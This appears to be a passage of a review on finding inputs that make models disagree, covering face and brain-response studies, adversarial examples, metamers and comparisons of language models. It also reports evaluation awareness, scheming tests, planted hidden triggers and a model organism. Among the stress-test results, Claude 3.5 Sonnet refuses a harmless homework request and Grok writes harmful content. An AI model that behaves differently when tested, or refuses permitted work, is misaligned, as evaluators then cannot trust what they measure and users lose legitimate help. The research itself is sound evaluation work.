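The best network depended on the type of face. On the controversial synthetic faces with varied poses, the inverse-rendering network and the autoencoder trained on photographs outperformed all the others, while the identification network that did best on photorealistic faces came second to last. Part of the reason may be, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, that networks do better on faces like those they were trained on. The inverse-rendering network was trained on the same kind of synthetic faces as the test, and the identification network was trained on photographs.

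They also report that networks trained on photographs typically matched people better than those trained on synthetic faces, even when the test faces were synthetic. On the controversial forward-facing sets, this advantage was 0.09 for identification and 0.22 for autoencoding. But when poses varied, the identification network trained on synthetic faces beat its counterpart trained on photographs by 0.19 on the controversial sets.

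When the researchers combined all six conditions, the networks for inverse rendering, identification from photographs and object categorisation performed best, with no significant differences among them. Guo and colleagues conclude that human face perception may both infer what produced an image and discard irrelevant variation. The experiment supports ruling out the two autoencoders as general accounts more strongly than it supports choosing among the three leading networks. All six networks were well below the noise ceiling.

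### Testing models on neurons and brain scans

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the image classifier ResNet-50, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. They recorded from face-selective areas in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, in two macaques. They fitted each network to the responses to 800 natural photographs. At many recording sites, the two networks then predicted the responses to new photographs almost equally well.

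The researchers next tested whether they could use each network to control the neurons. They chose the five most reliable sites in the first monkey and turned each of ten photographs into series of 11 images that a network predicted would raise or lower a site's response in regular steps. They made separate series for the two networks and showed them to the monkey the next day.

Images made with the adversarially trained network changed the neurons' firing much more predictably than images made with the standard one. The correlation between the intended and recorded responses averaged 0.855 for the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for the standard one. In the second monkey, the averages were 0.711 and 0.308. Judging by the images, this may be because the adversarially trained network emphasised the contours of whole faces, while the standard one relied more on local textures such as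 hair and fur.

In this control test, each network was judged on its own images, so one network might have produced images that were easier to respond to. Prince and colleagues therefore also made controversial images, for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. This comparison is fairer because both networks were tested on the same images. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. However, the study covers just two networks and a handful of recording sites in each of two animals.

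*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes a similar contrast between networks fitted to human brain scans. The researchers used small, targeted image changes, most of them invisible to people, to probe models of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. They note that the effect of such changes on real brain responses is unknown, so this study is weaker evidence about the brain than the macaque recordings.

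Some experiments have separated models without optimising any images. For *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (2025), Gifford, Cichy and colleagues scanned eight people while they looked at 284 images, including visual noise, single words, spiral patterns, line drawings and upside-down scenes. The researchers fitted several networks to each person's brain responses using earlier scans, in which the same people had viewed thousands of natural scenes.

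The unusual images widened the differences between the networks and changed some of the rankings. On natural scenes, the older network AlexNet predicted responses better in early visual areas, and a vision transformer did better in later ones. The difference in explained variation peaked at 10 percentage points. On the unusual images, the transformer did better in both early and later areas, and the difference peaked at 25 points.

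The researchers also compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on labelled images and the other on unlabelled ones. The largest difference between them grew from 5 to 10 points, and the network trained without labels did better in both early and later areas on the unusual images.

These figures describe the parts of the brain where the networks differed most, so typical differences were smaller. Most of the images were simple patterns that mainly activate early visual areas, so Gifford and colleagues consider the dataset best suited to testing models of those areas.

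### Images on which models agree

Selecting stimuli for agreement can help explain why so many networks score similarly on brain data. In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024) developed a way to select sentences and images by how much models agree on them. They concluded that networks resemble the brain because high-performing networks and brains converge on the same representations.

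Two other studies support this conclusion. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, separated networks' representations into dimensions and found that the ones most similar to human brain activity were those that many networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 networks and found that those with more widely shared dimensions predicted macaque brain activity better (r = 0.74).

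If a few shared dimensions account for most of the similarity, a standard brain score barely reflects the features that make a network distinctive. Controversial stimuli give those features more weight in the test, and every candidate network may match the brain less well on them.

The follow-up by Hosseini and colleagues measured how much vision models disagree on each image, and compared vision models with language models instead of brain data. When the researchers removed the quarter of images on which the vision models disagreed most, the match with language models improved in every combination they tested, and it got worse when they removed the quarter with the most agreement.

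However, models can agree on an image that human brains represent inconsistently. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) scored images by how consistently human brain responses represented them, and separately by how consistently artificial networks did. The two scores showed little correlation, even for high-level visual areas. Noise in the brain scans may explain part of this result. Still, it is a reason not to substitute agreement among models for measurements of people.

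### How much optimisation added

The face experiment gives the most direct comparison between optimising stimuli and simply varying them more, because it tested the two separately and together. Varying the pose of random synthetic faces increased the gap between the best and worst networks from 0.06 to 0.10. Optimising forward-facing faces instead increased it to 0.26, and doing both increased it to 0.32. Optimisation therefore helped much more than varying the pose in separating these six networks on synthetic faces.

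The saving in data can be estimated from the comparison between the inverse-rendering network and the autoencoder trained on synthetic faces. When poses varied, the gap between them was 2.60 times its standard error on random sets and 11.70 times on controversial ones. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so random sets would need about

(11.70/2.60)² ≈ 20

times as much data to show the difference equally clearly. That would mean roughly 2,900 participants instead of 144, assuming that the gap on random faces stayed the same. The larger gap does not mean that the networks differ more on ordinary faces, where the best estimate is still 0.07.

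Variety mattered more for identifying the best network for a given kind of face. On the synthetic faces with varied poses, every network that significantly beat another on random sets also did so on controversial ones. The identification network trained on photographs moved from near the bottom to the top only when the researchers changed the type of face. In the brain-scan study, unusual images also reversed some rankings without the researchers searching for images on which the models disagreed. But that study did not include optimised images, so we can't tell whether they would have revealed more.

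Varying the pose also did more than optimising the faces to expose the networks' shared shortcomings. On random forward-facing faces, the best network was 0.14 below the noise ceiling. Optimising those faces increased the shortfall to 0.25, while varying the pose without optimising increased it to 0.50. Doing both gave about the same shortfall, 0.47. This fits the way the search works, because it rewards disagreement between the networks and so isn't guided towards mistakes that all six make.

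## How adversarially found pairs differ from psychophysical stimuli

Psychophysics measures how changes in a physical stimulus affect what people perceive. A researcher designs the stimuli, and a person responds to them. For adversarially found pairs, an evaluator runs an optimiser to find inputs on which two AI systems disagree. The stimuli are then search results, the subjects are AI systems, and there is no obvious judge. Each difference affects what the results mean.

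### Who decides which response is worse

In the neuroscience experiments, the models were hypotheses about people, so researchers could use people's answers to choose between them. When the AI systems are themselves the objects of study, a disagreement is already a finding, because it shows that replacing one system with the other would change the response, though not which response is worse. Suppose an employee asks two assistants to clear old files from a shared folder. One deletes them, and the other first asks whether colleagues still need them. Measuring the assistants more closely won't settle which behaviour is better, but the evaluator could consult a written standard, such as the developer's published rules for the model, or ask experienced system administrators. It might also help to check whether anyone was still using the deleted files.

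A search for inputs on which models disagree doesn't require the correct answer, so the judge that supplies it can be slow and expensive. Golan and colleagues point out that their method needs the correct answer only once, after the optimisation has finished. They could therefore use human judgments, which would be far too slow to collect at every step of a search.

A judge may also find fault with both models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes a search for images on which two of four adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two models' labels, with ten people judging each image. They largely agreed with one another, and the majority view of the other nine predicted a participant's answer 85% to 87% of the time. But each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about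 chance, on the images designed to separate it from another classifier. The match was no better on images where all ten people agreed.

None of the six pairs of classifiers had a significant winner. An evaluator who asked only which model was better would have recorded six ties and missed that each model was wrong about half the time, often on images that people found clear. When the researchers simulated participants whose choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers, so the way they made the images did not force this result.

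### Named dimensions and free search

A classic psychophysical stimulus is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that people can see as facing either left or right. *How Long short-term memory artificial neural network, synthetic data, and fine-tuning improve the classification of raw EEG data* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 volunteers judged such cubes. A single number, *a*, set the balance of brightness between two groups of inner lines. The cube clearly faces left at 0 and right at 1, and is completely ambiguous at 0.5. The volunteers saw eight levels between 0.15 and 0.85. If someone's answers change between 0.45 and 0.55, the experimenter knows that only the balance of brightness changed in the picture.

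An optimiser changes many properties of an input at once instead of varying a single chosen one. The search for images that divided the four classifiers adjusted 130 numbers together, and a search over pixels adjusts thousands. The finished input may therefore differ from an ordinary one in many ways that nobody chose or named. The evaluator can see that the models disagree strongly, but not whether the disagreement depends on an object's shape, the background or a faint pattern that no person would notice.

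An experimenter who designs stimuli by hand can vary only the dimensions that someone has thought of, so the stimuli may miss a dimension on which the models differ.

### Controversial inputs and adversarial examples

A controversial input makes two models disagree. Golan and colleagues describe an adversarial example, which makes a model err, as the special case in which one of the two "models" is an oracle that always gives the correct answer.

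The table shows how the two ideas overlap for an image whose correct label is 7. Here, "adversarial" has a broad sense and covers any input that an optimiser produced and a model gets wrong.

| Model A's label | Model B's label | Controversial between A and B? | Adversarial for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | Yes | B |
| 3 | 9 | Yes | A and B |
| 3 | 3 | No | A and B |

An input that is controversial between two models must be adversarial for at least one of them, since two conflicting labels can't both be correct. But an adversarial example isn't always controversial, because both models may mislabel it in the same way. Finding few conflicts between two models therefore doesn't show that either is reliable.

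This argument assumes at most one correct answer. That is reasonable for a single handwritten digit but often false for a request to a language model. Two assistants may write quite different letters of complaint, and both may be fine.

When researchers make an adversarial example, they usually allow only small changes and assume that these don't affect the correct label. A larger change may turn a 7 into a 3, in which case a model that calls it a 3 is right. Researchers searching for controversial inputs can allow changes of any size, because the models disagree whatever the correct label is.

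### Predictive features that people cannot see

When an optimiser finds a conflict that looks meaningless, the model may be using a real pattern in the data that people can't see, and not malfunctioning. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

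E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

For example, suppose that the shape of the ears has an average of 0.5 in the first formula, and that a tiny change to the image can lower it by at most 0.1. The ears are then a robust feature, with a worst-case average of 0.4. A faint texture might start higher, at 0.6, but a change of the same size could lower it by 0.9, to −0.3. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, which favors using the texture. An adversary can then reverse the network's answer with a change that people don't notice.

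Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features can support classification by themselves. They slightly altered ordinary photographs so that an existing network gave each one a new label, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with those new labels. To a person, this training set looks completely mislabelled, since a photograph of a dog might carry the label "cat". They then tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

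| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would give 10%. The last row used a fixed rule, under which every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats and then get ordinary dogs wrong. The network still reached 43.7%, so it must have learned from patterns that are invisible to people but also occur in ordinary photographs.

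This account also explains why the same adversarial example often fools several models. Networks that learn from similar data are likely to pick up similar invisible features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a relabelled dataset made with ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this dataset. Two AI systems trained on much the same data may therefore share weaknesses that comparing them would not reveal.

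Later papers dispute how widely the argument applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the invisible features are much less useful when networks learn without labelled examples, whereas robust features remain useful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some invisible features are less alien than they seem, because they are entangled with patterns that people recognise. It also describes others that are independent of anything recognisable and come from artefacts in the dataset, such as camera traces in photographs of pets. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the philosophical question of whether people would use these features too if they could perceive them.

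In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that networks are vulnerable because they pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In small artificial models, changing the amount of packing changed how easily an adversary could fool the model. Adversarial training also changed the amount of packing, both in these models and in the image classifier ResNet-18. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the earlier account: adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack. Gorton and Lewis note that researchers still have no consensus on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples.

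Some adversarial examples may not involve features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues also allowed for causes other than features.

An evaluator can partly separate these explanations by training a second instance of model A. If both instances conflict with model B on an input, the cause is probably something consistent in A's training, such as a pattern in its data. If only one does, the cause is more likely a blind spot in that instance.

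Failures on controversial images can be specific to the models those images target. On images made to separate other pairs of models, the four robust classifiers matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, well above their results on images that targeted them. Seventeen other classifiers that played no part in the search scored between 60.7% and 73.2%. The researchers had only one trained copy of each model, so they couldn't tell whether the failures were specific to that copy. Either way, a set of controversial inputs will probably reveal less about a model that the search did not target. An evaluator who reuses last year's set on a new model may see fewer errors than a fresh search would find.

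### Inputs that a model treats as identical

Adversarial examples exploit changes that people ignore but a model does not. A model can also ignore changes that are obvious to people, and researchers study this opposite mismatch with metamers. The term comes from colour science, where it describes lights that have different spectra but look identical because they produce the same response in the eye.

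Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for artificial networks. They recorded the activations that a natural image produced at one layer, then adjusted a second image, starting from random noise, until its activations at that layer were almost the same. They accepted the result only if the two sets of activations matched far better than those of randomly chosen images and the network gave both images the same label. Every later layer works from the matched layer's activations, so it responds to the two images in nearly the same way.

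About 20 participants in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the originals. Their accuracy fell close to chance on metamers from the last layers of all ten standard networks, and many of these images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Two networks that recognised spoken words did too, and their metamers from late layers sounded like noise.

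Feather and colleagues showed late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 to 28 other networks, which, like people, generally did not assign them the original category. Across all the networks and layers, the metamers that people recognised best were also those that other networks recognised best. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network, rather than something that all artificial networks ignore and people notice.

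Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to people and to other networks, but metamers from late layers remained harder to recognise than natural images. Resistance to adversarial examples did not guarantee recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted adversarial examples equally well, yet people recognised one version's metamers much more easily than the other's.

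A metamer and its original can also serve as a controversial pair. The evaluator makes a metamer for model A and gives both inputs to model B. If B represents them very differently, the models disagree about the pair, and the evaluator has found it without running any optimisation on B. Making the metamer requires A's weights, but testing B requires only its activations, or its outputs if a difference in labels is enough. As a control, a second instance of A should also treat the two inputs as alike.

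The evaluator should match one model at a time. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that other models usually recognised fewer than 20% of late-layer metamers, but that recognition stayed high when the metamers matched the activations of several convolutional networks at once. An input that matches a whole group of models has probably lost the individual peculiarities that a comparison of two models is meant to find.

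### People and models as subjects

People get tired, lose concentration and remember their earlier answers, and the classifier study had to guard against all three. Each session lasted about 20 minutes and included 168 images of interest, five easy ones to check attention and 30 repeats to check consistency. The researchers excluded four of 64 participants, based on signs such as answers in under a second and long runs of identical answers. This left 10,080 judgments, ten for each image.

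The search for those images required far more responses from the classifiers. Each of the 2,688 runs could try 22 images in each of 500 rounds and show every image to two models, which allows up to about 59 million responses. Nobody could run such a search on a person, so although people may well have individual blind spots like those of the classifiers, researchers can't look for them in the same way. A model's poor score on images optimised against it is therefore not directly comparable with a person's score on the same images, which weren't optimised against that person.

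Models have other advantages as subjects. An evaluator can start a new conversation for each prompt, so an earlier prompt can't influence a later answer. The evaluator can also repeat one prompt hundreds of times and measure how much the answers vary by chance.

However, a language model may detect that a prompt is artificial. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered several questions about where a transcript came from, and the transcript's score was the share of "evaluation" answers. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

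The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. All three companies have since released newer models, so current models may score higher.

This experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when someone asks them, not whether they do so unprompted or act differently as a result. Li and colleagues cite other work on those questions. Apollo Research tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own aims, and in up to a third of runs the model reasoned about being evaluated. Several groups have also changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or removing the internal activity associated with test awareness.

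Two models can disagree on a prompt because only one of them recognises it as artificial. Suppose a new version of a model spots artificial prompts more often than the old one and behaves more cautiously when it does. The two versions would then disagree on many optimised prompts, even if they treated ordinary users the same way. To check for this, the evaluator could ask both versions, in separate conversations, whether each prompt looks like a test. If the versions conflict mainly on prompts where their answers to this question differ, recognition is a likely cause.

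A single question would not be enough. On transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "evaluation" when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked about the origin. Scores also depended on who wrote the text. Differences between the models that wrote the transcripts of real use accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judging model scored those by one Claude model as the most like real use. Controversial and ordinary prompts should therefore use conversation histories from the same source. But Li and colleagues note that asking about evaluation may itself prompt suspicion, and that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

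### Making the inputs easier to interpret

One remedy for strange inputs is to search only among those that a generator can produce. The researchers did this for the four robust classifiers, using a network called BigGAN. Golan and colleagues had earlier searched over pixels, and the images on which two robust models disagreed were often unrecognisable. Such an image is poor evidence about a model's boundary between lions and golden retrievers, because the model was not trained to handle images that show neither. The BigGAN images looked odd, but they all contained object-like shapes, and people classified them consistently.

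This search also used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients, so an evaluator could run it on a model available only through an online interface, as long as the interface returns probabilities. The main limitation is that the search can find only images the generator can produce. If two models differ on X-rays and the generator makes photographs of animals and vehicles, the search will miss the difference.

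For text, a third language model could play the same role if used to filter out improbable prompts. This filter removes strings of unrelated words, but also slang, typos and unusual formats, all of which real users produce. The third model has probably learned from much the same text as the two models being compared, so a strict filter would limit the search to prompts on which those two are most likely to agree.

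Guo and colleagues used slightly shifted copies of each face, and this kind of jitter makes a conflict less dependent on accidental details. A researcher could do something similar with text by varying the line breaks or the order of items in a list. Each extra copy requires more computation, and jitter excludes conflicts that occur only for one exact input.

Paraphrases test whether a conflict depends on the meaning of a prompt or on its wording. An evaluator could rewrite a controversial prompt in ten ways and count how many versions still divide the models. If nine do, the difference probably concerns what the prompt asks. If none does, the rate of conflict among such paraphrases is probably below 26%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The original conflict may still be important, because a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger, such as an exact password, would fail this test by design. The evaluator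 should therefore use paraphrases to sort conflicts rather than to discard them. Someone also has to check that the rewritten prompts mean the same thing as the original.

Graded versions of a pair restore some of the control that psychophysics offers. With images, an experimenter can add an optimised change in increasing amounts until people notice it, as Feather and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper on principal distortions. If the two images come from a generator, the experimenter can move from one image's settings to the other's in equal steps. If the models' answers diverge gradually, the models probably disagree along a broad dimension that someone may be able to name. If they conflict at one step but agree at the steps on either side, the cause is more likely a narrow quirk.

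There is no halfway point between two words, but an evaluator can change a text one phrase at a time. Suppose two versions of a request differ in the company name and the deadline. These invented figures show how often each model refuses.

| Version of the request | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 5% |
| New company name only | 5% | 60% |
| New deadline only | 10% | 5% |
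| Both changes | 10% | 65% |

The company name accounts for nearly all of the conflict, and the evaluator can now study it directly, for example by trying real and made-up names. The number of versions doubles with each additional differing phrase, so ten differences would require 1,024 versions. Mixing phrases from two prompts can also produce nonsensical sentences.

Any limit on naturalness may exclude the inputs that separate the models. In the metamer study, Feather and colleagues deliberately avoided such limits because they can make a network look more like people than it is. When they did add a preference for smooth images, metamers from a standard AlexNet became easier to recognise. The network had not changed, so the preference had only hidden part of its mismatch with people. Golan and colleagues likewise argue that natural images, even controversial ones, are not enough to test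 a model of perception.

Searches limited to natural-looking inputs can still find conflicts, as the BigGAN images show. An evaluator can measure the limit's effect by running the same search with no limit, a loose one and a strict one. Ordinary users could plausibly encounter a conflict found under the strict limit. A conflict found only without a limit still proves that the models differ, and it may matter a great deal if someone could enter the input that causes it on purpose.

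## Comparing language models by the prompts they answer differently

Researchers comparing today's language models use the logic of controversial stimuli, but most of their methods select or write prompts instead of optimising pairs of inputs. Golan and colleagues could optimise sentence pairs because every model in their study gave each sentence a probability. A chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs, and its developer may let outsiders see only the text. Comparing such answers requires reading them and judging how they differ, which another language model usually does.

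### Forcing a choice between two values

A model specification is a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. It may tell a model to assume that users mean well and also to withhold dangerous information, and some requests make it hard to do both. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated such requests in bulk. They started from a list of 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, and proceeded as follows:

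1. Draw 150,000 random pairs of values.
2. For each pair, have a language model write a user's request that forces a trade-off between the two values.
3. Have it write further versions in which the user clearly leans towards one value.
4. Collect answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
5. For each value, have Claude 4 Opus describe a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and match each model's answer to a point on that scale.

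In one prompt, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Doing the task as asked conflicts with giving good business advice.

The disagreement score of a request x is

D(x) = max over the two values of SD(r₁, …, r₁₂),

where rᵢ is model i's score for a value and SD is the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so this threshold guarantees that at least two models differ by 3 points or more. These invented scores show how it works:

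| Scores of the twelve models on one value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Six models at 3, six at 6 | 1.50 |
| Eleven models at 5, one at 0 | 1.38 |
| Eleven models at 6, one at 0 | 1.66 |

The second row falls short of the threshold even though one model's answer differs from all the others by 5 points. A separate count of outliers covers such cases by including any answer that differs by at least 4 points from those of at least nine of the other eleven models.

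The process produced more than 410,000 usable requests, and the main results are based on a more varied subset of over 300,000. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests in this subset, and more than 70,000 showed substantial divergence across most of the models. Because the researchers designed the requests to be contentious, these figures don't measure how often the models would disagree in everyday use.

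### When all five models fail their own specification

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether disagreement points to problems in a specification. They used five OpenAI models and OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one that was public at the time. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) read the specification and each answer. An answer failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

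| 1,000 requests drawn from | At least one model fails | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| All the generated requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those on which the twelve models disagree | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those on which the OpenAI models disagree | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when models answer a prompt very differently, their answers cover many possible strategies, so at least one model would probably have given a good answer if the specification clearly allowed one. When all five models fail, the rules may be contradictory or vague. For example, if a request for risky information may have a legitimate research use, complying may break a safety rule, and refusing may break the rule about assuming good intentions.

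Disagreement among the OpenAI models is a good sign that some model is breaking the rules, but a weaker sign that the rules are impossible to follow. Failure by all five models is 4.6 times as common on the requests that divide the OpenAI models, but failure by at least one model is also 3.4 times as common. Among requests with at least one failure, the share on which all five fail rises only from 4.6% to 6.2%.

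The judges also disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Two judges agreed about 72% of the time on average, but judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved:

(0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

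A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance, so this is moderate agreement. In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini accepted the refusal because the specification lets a model push back politely, while Claude objected because the specification lets users have their own material transformed.

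The results depend heavily on the judging rule. On the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five failed 9.7% of the time when judged by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure.

A search for disagreement misses prompts on which all the models fail in the same way. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges flagged every refusal, and Zhang and colleagues cite rules that no topic is off limits and that models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

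### What disagreement shows about character

On requests that the models answered differently, Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than the others, OpenAI models more often expressed efficiency, and Gemini and xAI's Grok more often expressed emotional depth. Some models expressed other values, such as business effectiveness, 4.5 times as often as others, but these differences did not clearly correspond to the developer.

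Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers, for nearly opposite reasons. Grok wrote a comedy routine about self-harm and suicide and told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined harmless requests, such as one to write a short sorting program for a student's homework.

These results don't show why the models answered differently. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet often disagreed about biology, mainly because Anthropic had added a safety filter to Opus. The filter blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology, so that disagreement is little evidence of either model's values. The disagreement score also uses only one answer per model, so it can't distinguish a stable preference from chance variation.

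In a summary of the study, Zhang and colleagues say that differences between the models may come from pretraining data or alignment procedures as well as from gaps in specifications. They also warn of bias, because the list of values came from Claude's conversations and Claude models did most of the scoring. Developers have since released models newer than all twelve, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest.

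### Letting an agent write the prompts

In the stress test, language models wrote all the requests before the researchers collected any answers. Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team (2026) instead built "diffing agents", language models that write new prompts in response to what they have found so far. Each investigation has at most ten turns and goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with one of 50 ordinary requests, such as a haiku about a rainy Monday morning.
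2. Send it to both models and read up to five answers from each.
3. Explore other topics until a pattern emerges, then state what the difference is and when it occurs.
4. Write new prompts to test the pattern, including some that might refute it.
5. Report the difference if it survives, or report that there is none.

The agent's instructions are to assume that the models are identical until the evidence is strong enough, and they include a warning about small samples. If a feature, such as a closing question, appears in half of each model's answers, the chance that it appears in all five answers from one model and none of the five from the other is 1 in 512. An agent that looked for 50 unrelated features of this kind on each of ten prompts could therefore expect about one such split by luck. Testing the pattern on new prompts would usually show that it was not a real difference.

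Google DeepMind ran the agent 50 times on each of several pairs of models. For each pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro then chose the three most interesting of nearly 50 findings. The team reports that the findings held up in spot checks.

| Models compared | Differences found |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when refusing requests about violence or weapons, while 3 Pro did so only if the prompt mentioned self-harm; only 3 Pro used emojis in texts such as enthusiastic speeches; the two chose different algorithms for Fibonacci numbers |
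| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.0 always refused unsafe requests with a stock phrase, while 2.5 sometimes complied and otherwise explained its refusal; 2.0 ended every answer with an extra line break; 2.0 often put the same heading after its code |
| Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 3 Flash met exact length limits that 2.5 Flash often missed; 3 Flash kept naming its heroes "Elias Thorne"; 2.5 Flash overlooked a missing indentation in code because it treated a line break as a space |

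### Tests with known answers

The simplest control is to give the agent the same model twice. Any difference it reports is then a false positive. Google DeepMind found false positives were generally rare. For comparison, a procedure with a 5% error rate would produce two or three in 50 runs.

The team expects that using separate agents to propose and to check differences would reduce the errors further. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) divides the work similarly. One language model typically reads 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, and a statistical test then checks it on answers to other prompts. Another safeguard is to limit the expected share of false findings among all those reported, as *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) does when discovering behaviours.

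Google DeepMind planted real differences between models to test whether the agent could find them. The team secretly instructed one of two otherwise identical models to behave differently, such as by answering in French, only when the prompt had a particular feature, called the trigger. The team used three behaviours and seven triggers. Some triggers, such as having fewer than 30 words, were present in all 50 starting prompts. Others were rarer, such as mentioning an animal (four prompts) or containing a spelling mistake (none).

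The agent could earn half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying the trigger, or a quarter for a narrower version of either. It often solved the problem fully or in part. For example, it noticed that one model avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks.

The agent was generally better at finding the behaviour than the trigger. In one run, the model was supposed to switch to British spelling when the prompt contained a spelling mistake. No starting prompt contained one, so the agent would have had to make a mistake itself to discover this. It instead reported a difference in how the models answered the question "Are you Gemini?" and scored zero. Google DeepMind cautions that the gap may depend on which behaviours and triggers the team chose.

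The team also compared the agent with a nearly identical one that could query only one model. This test used subtler behaviours: answers about 10% longer than usual, the opposite convention for writing mathematics, or the opposite indentation in Python code. The agent with two models almost always did better.

In one case, the altered model changed its indentation when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with two models noticed that one indented by four spaces and the other by two, but it missed the connection with animals. The agent with one model reported that all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were called Barnaby. That report may well have been true, but the planted instruction hadn't caused the pattern. An auditor who sees only one model has to guess what is normal for it, and two-space indentation looks unremarkable on its own.

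### A trained trait that the agent missed

Changing a model by training it is a more realistic test than planting instructions outside it. Google DeepMind used a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. This one was a version of Google's small Gemma 2 model trained to assume that the user is a woman, for instance when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. The agent compared it with ordinary Gemma 2.

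The agent found several differences, but not this one. It reported that the altered model wrote shorter, plainer answers, solved puzzles without showing its work, and no longer said it was an AI when a question involved safety. The differences the team spot-checked seemed real.

Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the model organism rather than the agent, because the training had changed much more than the intended trait and some of the side effects were easier to notice. This is a fair criticism of the model organism as a test, but the failure still partly reflects a weakness in the agent. A real update also changes many things at once, and the most dangerous change may not be the most noticeable. The agent's instructions are also to stop once it has validated one difference, so 50 runs could keep returning the same few conspicuous ones. An evaluator could give each new run a list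 of the earlier findings and ask for a different one.

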